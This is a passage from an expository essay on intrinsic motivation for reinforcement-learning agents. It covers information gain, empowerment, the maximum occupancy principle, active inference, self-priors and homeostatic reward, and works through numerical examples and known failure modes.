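$$I_M = \sum_{s,a} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{\hat p(s' \mid s,a)}$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the agent's estimate. An agent can't calculate this, because it doesn't know $p$. It can calculate how far it expects the total to fall if it takes a particular action, and Little and Sommer call this the predicted information gain. For the coin, the missing information is 0.279 bits on average before the first flip and 0.197 after it, so the predicted gain is 0.082 bits. The figure is lower than the 0.279 bits learned about the bias because it measures how much better the agent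 can forecast the next flip.

They ran their agents in 200 random worlds of each of three kinds. In one kind, each state offered an action with a single fixed result, one with two equally likely results, and one with three. Choosing the action with the highest predicted gain beat choosing at random, even without planning ahead, because a single try reveals everything about the first action and a random explorer wastes time repeating it. In another kind, any action could lead to any of ten states, and random choice was already about as good as possible. They also tested agents that sought out the states they had visited least. These did better than random in mazes, the third kind, but worse in the other two, since a rarely visited state may offer little to learn.

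Real robots don't have a neat table of states. VIME, which Rein Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, applies the same idea to a neural network that predicts the next observation. The agent holds an approximate belief over the network's weights $\theta$, and its reward is the amount by which each new observation $o$ shifts that belief:

$$r_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\theta \mid \text{history}, o)\ \Vert\ p(\theta \mid \text{history})\,\big]$$

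$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. Averaged over the observations the agent might receive, this reward is the expected information gain about $\theta$. VIME calculates the gain after each observation, which can be a weakness. In Little and Sommer's tests, an older method that rewarded past gains in knowledge did worse at first than random action, significantly so in two of the three kinds of world. This is presumably because after a large gain from an action, there is often less left to learn from it.

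Learning progress is a cheaper substitute. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer rewarded robots for improvement in their predictions. In Belikov's version, the agent compares its error on the same event before and after an update to its model:

$$r_t = \lVert f_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert - \lVert f_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

Suppose a robot is rewarded when its prediction error falls, and it can watch coin flips, open a familiar drawer or practise stacking blocks. Its error on the coin stays high and its error on the drawer stays near zero, so neither yields any reward. Its error on the blocks is falling, so it practises stacking until it stops improving. This method has trouble with very hard activities, which may show no progress for a long time. It can also reward the robot twice for learning the same thing, if the robot forgets what it learned about the blocks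 while learning something else and then relearns it.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues nonetheless list the noisy television as a paradox for agents that maximise information gain, because a viewer who doesn't know that the screen is random keeps watching in case there is something to learn. Whether this happens depends on the agent's model. The agent with the coin has only one thing to find out, so it loses interest. An agent that thinks the flips might also encode a long message has more possibilities to eliminate and would watch for longer. Belikov's example shows a different problem. If the agent counts information about the current state of the world instead of how the world works, every throw of a fair die gives it $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits, however many times it has thrown the die.

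### Rewarding control

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures how much an agent can affect what it will sense. Salge and colleagues introduce the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, although they have no bottle to open at the moment and have never calculated how often they will need it. They prefer to keep the option open. The formula is

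$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[\,H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the action, $S'$ is what the agent senses afterwards, and $I$ is the mutual information between them. Engineers would call this the capacity of a channel that runs from the agent's motors, through the world, to its sensors. The first entropy is high when many different results are possible, and the second is low when each action has a predictable result.

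If every action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Take an agent on a grid that can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. In the open it can end up on five different squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. Next to one wall it can end up on four, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so it can end up on only three, which gives $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore moves away from the corner.

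The formula takes the maximum mutual information over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the agent in the corner chose among its five actions at random, it would stay put three times out of five, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. This rises to 1.58 bits if the agent makes each of the three results equally likely. The agent doesn't have to act this way, because empowerment measures what it could do, whatever it usually does. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement of Moreno-Bote and colleagues that an intrinsic reward depend on the policy, although they give empowerment as an example of an intrinsic reward.

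Longer sequences of actions can reveal more. With five moves, the agent in the open can reach 61 squares (5.93 bits) and the agent in the corner 21 (4.39 bits). Belikov gives a case in which single steps reveal nothing. An agent sets two switches one after the other, and a lamp then lights only if the settings differ. Setting the first switch has no visible result. If the agent sets the second without remembering the first, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whichever setting it chooses. One-step empowerment is zero both times, but the two actions together control the lamp completely and have an empowerment of 1 bit. However, each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences by five.

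An agent can also estimate its control while it learns. It trains a network $q$ to guess which action led from one state to the next, and earns

$$r_t = \log_2 q(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}) - \log_2 \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is its own policy. If it chooses evenly among five moves and the network can always tell which one it made, the reward is $0 - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{5}$ = 2.32 bits, as before. On average this reward never exceeds the true empowerment.

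The coin-flip screen does not attract such an agent, because nothing the agent does affects the coin. An unexplored room does not attract it either, unless it expects to have more options there. Salge and colleagues say they did not design empowerment for exploration. An agent with high empowerment can be satisfied where it is, however little it knows about the rest of the world. They see empowerment as a complement to curiosity, which gives an agent a reason to find out what its actions do in the first place.

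### Rewarding open futures

The maximum occupancy principle goes further than the other proposals because it treats every ordinary reward as a means. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) suggest that animals act to keep taking varied actions and reaching varied states, and that rewards such as food are "the means to occupy path space, not the goal per se". This reverses the instrumental view of sensing, which holds that an animal explores in order to eat.

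The value of a state is the variety that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's own actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of variety that is smooth, gives more credit to less likely paths, and adds up over the parts of a path.

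With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma \bar V}$, where $\bar V$ is the expected value of the state it leads to. Suppose an agent must choose between three doors. Behind the first it will have four equally good choices at every step forever, and behind the second it will have two. Behind the third is a deadly pit, where it can only lie still. A room with $n$ choices has a value of $\ln n / (1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the first room has a value of 13.9, the second 6.9 and the pit 0. The agent is 512 times as likely to choose the first door as the second, and about 262,000 times as likely to choose it as the pit. It has no explicit rule to stay alive, but it avoids the pit because it would have no choices there.

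Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in simulation. They compared their occupancy agent with one rewarded for food in a building with four rooms, each containing a food source. They added enough random actions to the food-seeking agent's behaviour that the two survived equally long. The food-seeking agent spent most of its time beside one food source, while the occupancy agent travelled through all four rooms and headed straight for food when its energy ran low. In another test, a mouse had to lure a cat away from the food by leading it round an obstacle. A mouse rewarded for staying alive ran clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits, while the occupancy mouse ran about equally often in both directions.

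These comparisons show that the principle produces varied behaviour without a separate reward for food, but not that animals follow it. The rival agents' behaviour varied only because the experimenters added randomness, so it is not surprising that it varied less.

The agent's apparent drive to survive also depends on how the designer sets up the world. Kiefer argues that the principle relies on a survival constraint hidden in the way the model divides the world into actions and states. In one test by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, for example, a simulated four-legged robot learned to stay on its feet, walk and jump without being told to, but the simulation treated any fall as death. A real robot on its back could still wave its legs in many different ways, and an agent that sought only variety might stay there doing that.

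Counting actions can also reward choices that make no difference. If a wall has five buttons that do nothing, pressing them at random gives an action entropy of 2.32 bits, but empowerment is zero because every press has the same result. Moreno-Bote and colleagues accept a version of this problem that they call the grand roulette, in which a gambler who wants varied paths might stay for ever at a table with countless possible bets.

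*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the maximum occupancy principle to agents that can't see everything. The agent lived on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in opposite corners, and could tell whether a source had food only by going there. Its objective included no reward for finding out, but it checked the corners because it needed energy to keep moving. Under this principle, both food and information are therefore means rather than goals.

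The agent made 13.3 trips between the two sources per thousand steps. An agent built on active inference, which combines preferences and information in one objective, made 3.8 with settings that gave it a similar lifespan and similarly varied actions. An empowerment agent stayed near one source, partly because it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away. These results are limited evidence for ranking the theories, because they come from one test in a small world and Moreno-Bote helped develop the maximum occupancy principle.

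### A bonus or the whole objective

Designers use intrinsic rewards in two ways that suggest different answers about what exploration is for. The more common one adds the intrinsic reward to a task reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

The weight $w$ usually matters most early on, because the agent's surprise or information gain shrinks as it learns and the task reward comes to dominate. Using surprise or information gain in this way fits the instrumental view.

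The best-known results come from video games and show that an exploration bonus can help when rewards are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge* a player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points, so agents that explored at random learned almost nothing. In 2018 random network distillation, without demonstrations to copy, averaged about 8,000 points, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player. By 2020 Agent57, a DeepMind system that used a related bonus, had beaten the standard human score on all 57 games in a common test set.

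In the other use, the agent gets no task reward. The agent that Pathak and colleagues trained in 2017 got through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* on curiosity alone, and in 2018 Burda, Pathak and others trained agents this way in 54 environments. Many scored well without being rewarded for points, partly because game designers put new scenery further on and send characters who die back to a familiar beginning. A curious agent therefore has a reason to stay alive and advance. Curiosity alone might not make a robot useful in a warehouse, where the most novel thing it could do might be to push over a shelf.

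Little and Sommer's agents explored only to learn, and the knowledge they gained then helped them navigate and collect rewards. An agent can therefore pursue information as a final goal at one stage and use it as a means at the next. Salge and colleagues hope that seeking empowerment will likewise prepare an agent for later goals, but warn that it won't help if somebody later sets a goal in a place with few options. For example, empowerment gives an agent no reason to enter a narrow cupboard, even if the mug it will later have to fetch is inside.

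With unlimited computing power, a designer who wants the agent to score points could drop the curiosity bonus. If curiosity is the agent's only objective, though, dropping it leaves the agent with nothing to pursue, so information is a final goal for that agent. The goal is still predefined, because Burda's two networks and the rule that compares them were in place before training began.

### How the rewards go wrong

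An agent that avoids the noisy television can still be distracted by other things. Suppose a second screen has ten buttons, each of which brings up a different picture that the agent knows well. The table shows how much reward each screen would provide.

| What the designer rewards | Screen of fair coin flips | Screen with ten buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 bit a flip, for ever | 0 |
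| Random network distillation | Falls to 0 | 0 |
| Information gain about the model | Falls to 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | Falls to 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 3.32 bits, for ever |
| Maximum occupancy (own actions only) | 0 | 3.32 bits a press, for ever |

Belikov calls the second kind of trap "camping on a toy" and compares it to compulsive gaming. The toy can be another agent. If one agent sends any of eight messages at random and another always answers each one with its own distinct reply, the sender has 3 bits of control over what it hears next. If the two take turns as sender, both can earn the maximum reward without saying anything useful.

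A positive $\beta$ in the occupancy formula brings back the first trap, because the agent then values unpredictable results for their own sake. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of their four rooms noisy, so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. The higher they set $\beta$, the more time the agent spent in the noisy room. The room attracted the agent less when they made it more far-sighted, since an agent that can't control its movements can't reliably reach food.

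Other failures come from the way programmers compute a reward. Belikov describes programs that rescale novelty within each batch of recent experience, so the most novel episode always gets a high score. If all the episodes become more alike, tiny differences between them still earn a full reward, and the agent can explore less and less without its score falling. Another method rewards an agent for learning skills that an observer can tell apart by where the agent goes. In an open circle, the agent can satisfy the observer while staying near the centre, by taking one small step in a different direction for each skill.

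Belikov suggests combining rewards so that one makes up for another's weakness. For example, a bonus for distance from earlier positions would drive the agent in the circle outwards. But he doubts that any reward alone can prevent camping, because people who love video games stop playing partly to eat. He therefore proposes a simulated world of predators and prey in which every action uses energy and a tired agent loses control of its movements, so that staying with a toy eventually makes the toy less rewarding. The experiment would include a version in which low energy has no effect on movement, to check that the agents hunt because they need food and not because prey is interesting to chase. Belikov has not yet reported results.

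## Active inference: preferences and information in one objective

A designer who adds a curiosity bonus to a task reward has to choose its weight. Supporters of active inference argue that an agent needs no such bonus, because seeking good outcomes and seeking information are two parts of one quantity. The theory grew out of neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living things persist by keeping their sensory input unsurprising. An active inference agent prefers plans with low expected free energy, a score that falls when a plan is likely to bring about outcomes the agent prefers and when it is likely to be informative. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a robot looks behind a box to get the mug or to find out what is there, because the score includes both.

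Supporters differ in how much they claim. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, presents active inference agents as close relatives of reinforcement learning in which beliefs and preferences drive action without a reward function. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) claim much more in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, arguing that any agent meeting certain physical assumptions behaves as if it were minimising expected free energy.

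### Two ways to split the score

In place of a reward function, the designer usually gives the agent a target distribution $\tilde p$, which assigns high probability to the observations it should prefer. For a plan $\pi$ and one future moment, the expected free energy is

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state and $o$ is the observation. $Q(o,s \mid \pi)$ is the agent's prediction of both if it follows the plan $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that prediction. $Q(s \mid \pi)$ is what the agent will believe about the state just before it observes anything. The logarithms are natural, so $G$ is in nats. For a longer plan, the agent adds the scores for each moment.

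Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, get the best-known split by writing the target as $\tilde p(o,s) = \tilde p(o)\,Q(s \mid o)$, where $Q(s \mid o)$ is the agent's belief after the observation. Preferences then affect what the agent would like to see but not what it would conclude from seeing it. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}[\ln \tilde p(o)]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s \mid o)\,\Vert\,Q(s \mid \pi)\big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

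Pragmatic value is high when the agent expects observations it prefers. The other term is the expected information gain about the hidden state. Both terms are subtracted, so more of either lowers a plan's score.

The information gain is also the entropy of the predicted observations minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the state. Putting that into the formula gives the other standard split:

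$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\Vert\,\tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\,H[P(o \mid s)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the distance between what the agent expects to observe and what it prefers to observe. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observation would be even if the state were known, as determined by the sensor model $P(o \mid s)$. Da Costa and colleagues compare avoiding ambiguity to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where looking will show whether they are there.

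They also measure risk over hidden states instead of observations, which affects the claim of unity. Risk plus ambiguity then equals the score exactly, but the split into pragmatic value and information gain gives only a lower bound on it. The score exceeds that bound whenever the target and the agent's own beliefs would lead to different conclusions from the same observation.

### A maze with a cue

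Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze. Food is in the left or right arm with equal probability, and a cue in a third arm shows which. The agent has two moves, and a door shuts behind it if it enters the left or right arm. The target distribution makes food $e^c$ times as probable as any other single observation, so $c$ is the strength of the preference for food in nats.

An example is one visit to the cue with $c = 2$. The five possible observations are food, an empty arm, the cue's two readings, and nothing (in the middle). The target gives food a probability of 0.65 and each of the others 0.088. The agent expects one of the cue's readings, so the visit's pragmatic value is $\ln 0.088 = -2.43$. The cue removes all uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, an information gain of $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The score is therefore 2.43 − 0.69 = 1.74.

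The other split, into risk and ambiguity, gives the same figure. The agent expects each reading with probability 0.5, but the target distribution assigns each one 0.088, so the risk is $\ln(0.5/0.088) = 1.74$. An accurate cue has no ambiguity, so the total is also 1.74. If the cue were right only 80% of the time, the risk would be the same, but the ambiguity would be 0.50 and the score 2.24.

Comparing whole plans only requires scoring food as $-c$ and every other observation as 0, because the rest of the pragmatic term is the same for every two-move plan. An agent that goes to the cue and then to the arm the cue indicates always finds the food and scores $-c - 0.69$. An agent that guesses an arm finds food half the time and scores $-c/2 - 0.69$. It gains the same 0.69 nats of information because an empty arm reveals where the food is just as well as the cue does.

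At $c = 0$ the agent has no preference for food, and the two plans tie, both better than staying in the middle. Each extra nat of preference improves the score of visiting the cue first by 1 and that of guessing by 0.5, so the cue's advantage is $c/2$. This equals the cue's value of information to an agent that cares only about food. The information term makes an agent with no preference for food leave the middle, but it doesn't affect the choice between the cue and an arm.

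The information term can also favour observations that don't help the agent find the food. Suppose a fourth arm holds a panel that may be any of eight colours, and the designer has included the colour among the hidden states. Seeing the panel gains the agent $\ln 8 = 2.08$ nats, none of which helps it find the food. The table gives the scores, and the lowest in each row is the best.

| Strength of preference, $c$ | Stay in the middle | Guess an arm | Cue, then the arm it shows | Panel, then guess an arm |
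|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −2.77 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.69 | −2.69 | −3.77 |
| 4 | 0 | −2.69 | −4.69 | −4.77 |
| 6 | 0 | −3.69 | −6.69 | −5.77 |

The agent goes to the panel until $c$ exceeds 4.16, and then to the cue. Both terms are in nats, and Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, say that this balances them automatically. But the designer still has to decide how many nats food is worth, and that choice sets the balance between the terms, as the weight on a curiosity bonus does. As Kiefer says, the preference distribution in practice works much like an ad hoc reward function.

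The table also suggests that it makes sense to ask which term drives a movement. At $c = 2$ the agent visits the panel because of the information term, and without that term it would go to the cue. At $c = 6$ it visits the cue with or without the information term. The two goals remain distinct when added together, and information is a final goal here because the score counts it for its own sake.

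These figures assume that the agent can plan to follow the cue. In the version that Millidge and colleagues analyse, a plan is a fixed sequence of moves, and the agent scores each move separately. "Cue, then left" finds food only half the time, so the cue loses its advantage of $c/2$, and only the information term still favours visiting it. An agent that visits the cue anyway can replan after reading it and enter the correct arm. The information term then works like a bonus for a short-sighted planner. Millidge and colleagues suspect that a principled solution would need to link the time steps together and model how the agent learns.

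### Where the information term comes from

For supporters, the appeal of the theory is that nobody had to add the information term. The argument starts with perception. Given an observation $o$, the agent's free energy is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid o)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid o) - \ln p(o,s)\big]$$

where $p(o,s)$ is the agent's model of how states and observations go together. $F$ is never less than the surprise of the observation, $-\ln p(o)$, and equals it when $Q(s \mid o)$ is the correct Bayesian belief. An agent that lowers $F$ therefore improves its beliefs. If the agent always minimises free energy, the argument continues, it should also choose the plans that it expects to minimise free energy later, and those plans turn out to be informative.

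Millidge and colleagues object that expected free energy isn't the free energy of the future. Carrying the formula for $F$ forward and averaging over possible observations gives

$$F_{\text{future}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid o) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

$F_{\text{future}}$ uses the belief after the observation, where $G$ uses the belief before it. Millidge and colleagues split $F_{\text{future}}$ into a preference term plus the information gain, so minimising it appears to discourage exploration. Subtracting the information gain from $F_{\text{future}}$ gives $G$. They conclude that the information term is in $G$ "by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy.

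They also point out that $F_{\text{future}}$ is an upper bound on the agent's expected surprise, measured against its preferences, so lowering it keeps surprise low. If the agent infers well, $G$ equals the expected surprise minus the information gain. An agent can then lower $G$ by seeking information without lowering its surprise, even though the free energy principle says organisms must keep surprise low.

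"Discourage" is probably too strong. In an appendix, Millidge and colleagues also write $F_{\text{future}}$ as the expected surprise plus the error in the agent's inference. If the inference is perfect, only the preference term remains, and the agent is indifferent to information for its own sake. It would then be the reward maximiser of the instrumental view. In the maze, with plans that can follow the cue, it would visit the cue whenever $c$ is above zero and would never choose the panel over it. The main objection still holds, because this agent doesn't explore for the sake of information either.

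Kiefer offers a defense of the difference between the formulas. He treats $G$ as the agent's prior belief about which plans it will follow, and the ordinary free energy of each plan as a separate quantity that the agent combines with this prior. A prior has to use the belief the agent will have before the observation arrives, and this is where the information gain comes from. This explains how the two formulas fit together in one scheme, but it doesn't show that an agent must have this prior rather than one based on preferences alone.

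Da Costa and colleagues avoid the objection by starting from physics instead of from $F$. They assume that agents are "precise", meaning that the full course of events outside an agent determines everything it senses and does. In the simplest case, with a finite number of possible histories, the rest takes one line. Let $s$ be the course of outside events, $o$ what the agent senses and $a$ what it does. Since $s$ fixes both of the others, $P(s,a) = P(s,o) = P(s)$, and so

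$$\ln P(s \mid a) - \ln P(s,o) = \ln\frac{P(s,a)}{P(a)\,P(s,o)} = -\ln P(a)$$

The left side, averaged over what would follow from $a$, is the expected free energy. A course of action therefore has low expected free energy exactly when the agent is likely to take it.

The proof is sound, but it gives the agent no reason to explore. Its preference distribution is the probability of what will happen, which Da Costa and colleagues interpret as what the agent prefers. Under this interpretation, a moth that keeps circling a lamp prefers to circle lamps. The ambiguity term also disappears in this simple case, because outside events completely determine what the agent senses. Ambiguity returns when the agent uses a coarser model of the world, as any real agent must, but the proof does not include the agent's model.

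Da Costa and colleagues also describe the framework as universal, because any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with suitable predictions and preferences. That would include a robot rewarded only for fetching mugs, so describing the robot as an active inference agent can't show that it values information for its own sake.

### Matching a distribution instead of maximising a reward

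Millidge and colleagues do not want to give up the information term, and they say that nothing in their argument rules out using $G$ in practice. They propose another objective that contains the term for a clearer reason, which is that the agent tries to make the future it predicts match the future it wants:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o,s \mid \pi)\,\Vert\,\tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

Unlike $G$, the free energy of the expected future becomes the ordinary free energy once the observation has arrived, so the agent can use one objective for both perceiving and planning.

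Matching a distribution differs from maximising a reward. Suppose the target distribution gives apples a probability of 0.8 and pears 0.2. A reward maximiser that values apples more than pears takes an apple every time. An agent that matches the target takes a pear one time in five, so it values some variety in what it observes. Observations can vary because they reveal different states or because the sensor is noisy, and an agent that values variety will favour both kinds of variation.

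The new objective has the same problem. With the target written as before, it equals the risk term of $G$ without the ambiguity term. In the maze with $c = 2$, one visit to a cue scores 1.74 whether the cue is accurate, right 80% of the time, or no better than a coin flip. The expected free energies for these three cues are 1.74, 2.24 and 2.43. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that their objective draws the agent towards unpredictable observations, and count this as a further exploratory term. This attraction could also lead the agent to the noisy television.

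Hafner and colleagues started from the same kind of divergence in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020). The agent has an actual distribution $A(o,s)$ over its sensory inputs and its internal representations of them, and a target distribution $\tau(o,s)$. It perceives by adjusting its representations and acts by changing its inputs, and both bring $A$ closer to $\tau$. The target expresses the agent's preferences and is also the model it uses to interpret its inputs.

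In *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021), Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues split Hafner's objective into a preference term and an information term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{A(s)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[A(o \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tau(o)\big] + \Big(-\mathbb{E}_{A(o)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[A(s \mid o)\,\Vert\,A(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{A(o)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[A(s \mid o)\,\Vert\,\tau(s \mid o)\big]\Big)$$

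The term with the minus sign inside the large brackets rewards information gain, and the term after it penalises the agent if its conclusions differ from those the target would support. The designer's choice of target determines which term outweighs the other.

Suppose a cue reads "left" or "right", and the target gives a probability of 0.45 to each pair in which the reading agrees with the agent's representation of where the food is, and 0.05 to each pair in which they disagree. If the agent represents the food's true place, an accurate cue is 0.11 nats from this target and a coin-flipping cue is 0.51, so the agent prefers to be informed. If the target instead makes all four pairs equally likely, the accurate cue is 0.69 nats away and the coin-flipping cue matches perfectly. A designer who specifies only how often food should turn up, and doesn't connect representations to observations,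 gets an agent with a narrow reward that consults a cue only if the food is worth the penalty. With the same formula, a target that works as a detailed model of the world produces an agent that seeks information quite generally.

Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*. They separated active inference into how the agent updates its beliefs, how it approximates that calculation, how it scores future actions and how it picks one. They then showed that expected free energy could be replaced in the scoring step while the rest stayed much the same. Alternatives include empowerment, predictive information, which measures how much information past sensory input carries about future input, and knowledge seeking, which rewards learning about the environment.

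Agents using these replacements could behave very differently in the maze. An empowerment agent, for example, would have a reason to avoid the food arms because the doors shut behind it. Biehl and colleagues show formally that an agent can use the inference machinery of active inference without the motivations that expected free energy would give it. Their result doesn't establish which score an animal uses.

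### A simulated infant and a sticker

Kim and colleagues tried to get preferences from the agent's own experience instead of from a designer. Their agent records how often it has had each combination of sensations and uses this record, which they call a self-prior, as its target distribution. It then acts to make its sensations familiar.

Kim and colleagues tested it on a simulated infant with a sticker on its arm. In the simpler version, the right hand can be in any of five positions, three of them above touch sensors on the left arm. The agent feels where its hand is and which sensors are active, which gives 40 possible observations. At each step it compares all 81 sequences of four moves. At first the agent preferred all observations equally and ignored a sticker. The researchers then let it move at random for 10,000 steps without a sticker. It came to expect a single touch under its hand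 when the hand was over the arm, and no touch otherwise.

After that, a sticker at position 1 produced a touch while the hand was at position 4, a combination the agent had not experienced before. The agent moved its hand to the sticker, where the two touches merged into one and the sensation became familiar. When the experimenters moved the sticker to position 3, the hand followed. After they left it there for another 20,000 random steps, the agent no longer reached for it consistently, but it still reached for a sticker at position 1.

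The reaching came entirely from the agent's preference for familiar sensations, though an onlooker might take it for curiosity. Kim and colleagues had given the agent an accurate model of its body and surroundings, so it had nothing to learn and the information term was the same for every movement.

In a more realistic version, the agent learned its model with neural networks and had an 80-by-30 grid of touch sensors on its left forearm. It could remove a sticker by keeping its hand on the sticker for ten steps in a row. Kim and colleagues report that, on average over 64 runs (eight trained models, each in eight set-ups), expected free energy fell as the hand reached the sticker and was lowest once the sticker was gone. Before reaching it, the agent sometimes accepted less familiar sensations, such as feeling its hand and the sticker in different places. A fall in expected free energy is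 weaker evidence of reaching than a count of removed stickers would be, because the agent is trained to lower that score.

Kim and colleagues call a motive intrinsic if the agent sets the standard for itself. A robot that keeps its battery at 50% because an engineer chose that number therefore has an extrinsic motive, even though it reads its own gauge. The self-prior fits this definition more clearly in the simpler version than in the realistic one. In the realistic version, half of the recorded episodes included a sticker, but the researchers selected the data for the self-prior so that only about 5% did. They wanted to mimic an infant who rarely has stickers on its arm, but their selection also helped determine what the agent would find familiar. It is also debatable whether a preference learned this way is the agent's own. The agent could learn to prefer an arm with a sticker to a bare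 one, but its designers supplied the rule that it should prefer whatever is familiar.

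## Agents that keep up their own values

If the simulated infant never reaches the sticker, its sensations stay unfamiliar, but the program keeps running. A real infant that stopped feeding would die, and its interest in food would end with it. Some researchers think that this kind of dependence makes a goal an agent's own. "Value maintenance" is a label for several such accounts, which their authors call homeostatic reinforcement learning, enactivism and goal possession, among other names.

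On these accounts, an agent explores to maintain its goal, or the conditions that make the goal matter. An animal looks around because it needs food, shelter and warning of predators, and if it stopped finding them it would soon die and have no goals. Depending on the account, the agent may have to maintain its blood sugar, a living body or a commitment in a computer's memory.

### Reward as relief from a need

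In most reinforcement learning, a designer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the agent's bodily needs instead. They describe the agent's internal condition $H$ as a list of levels $h_i$, such as blood glucose and temperature, each with a set point $h_i^*$. The homeostatic drive is the distance from the set points:

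$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

The constants $n$ and $m$ control how heavily large deviations count. If an outcome changes the levels by $K$, its reward is the fall in drive:

$$r(H,K) = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

With $n = 4$, $m = 2$ and a single level, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 100 and a meal adds 20. At level 60, the meal lowers the drive from 40² = 1,600 to 20² = 400, so it is worth 1,200. At level 90, it leaves the animal as far above the set point as it was below, so it is worth nothing. At level 95, it is worth −200.

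Other needs affect the value of the meal. If the animal at level 60 is also 60 units short of water, the same meal is worth only about 317, because thirst makes up most of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in real animals. For example, a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

An agent that earns rewards for relief might seem to have a reason to starve itself first. If it lets its energy fall from 60 to 20 and then fills up to 100, it loses 4,800 and gains 6,400. The total is 1,600, the same as for filling up at once. Discounting breaks the tie. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the later gain counts for only 5,760, which leaves 960, so the agent does better to eat straight away. Keramati and Gutkin prove that for any path that ends at the set point,

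$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The starting drive $D(H_0)$ is fixed, so an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the set point.

Such an agent can act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, experimenters gave rats a cue and then an ethanol injection every day. Ethanol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. When the experimenters gave the cue alone, the rats' temperature rose above normal. A simulated homeostatic agent learned the same early response, because warming up in advance reduced its total deviation. For the same reason, an agent could learn to look for food before it is hungry.

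Keramati and Gutkin also asked how an agent could learn to avoid fatal conditions without experiencing them. Their simulated agent had one internal level, which started at 30 and had a set point of 0. The agent could raise or lower the level by one unit per trial, and at first it had no preference between the two. An agent that chooses at random rarely goes far in one direction, since the probability of ten steps in a row away from the set point is 1 in 1,024. Each step away is also a punishment, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. In a million trials, the agent never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61, and the average level settled at the set point.

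These agents stayed within bounds, but the simulation had no fatal level. If a deviation of 50 had been fatal, at least one of them would have died. Each action also changed the level by only one unit, while a real animal can die from eating one poisonous berry.

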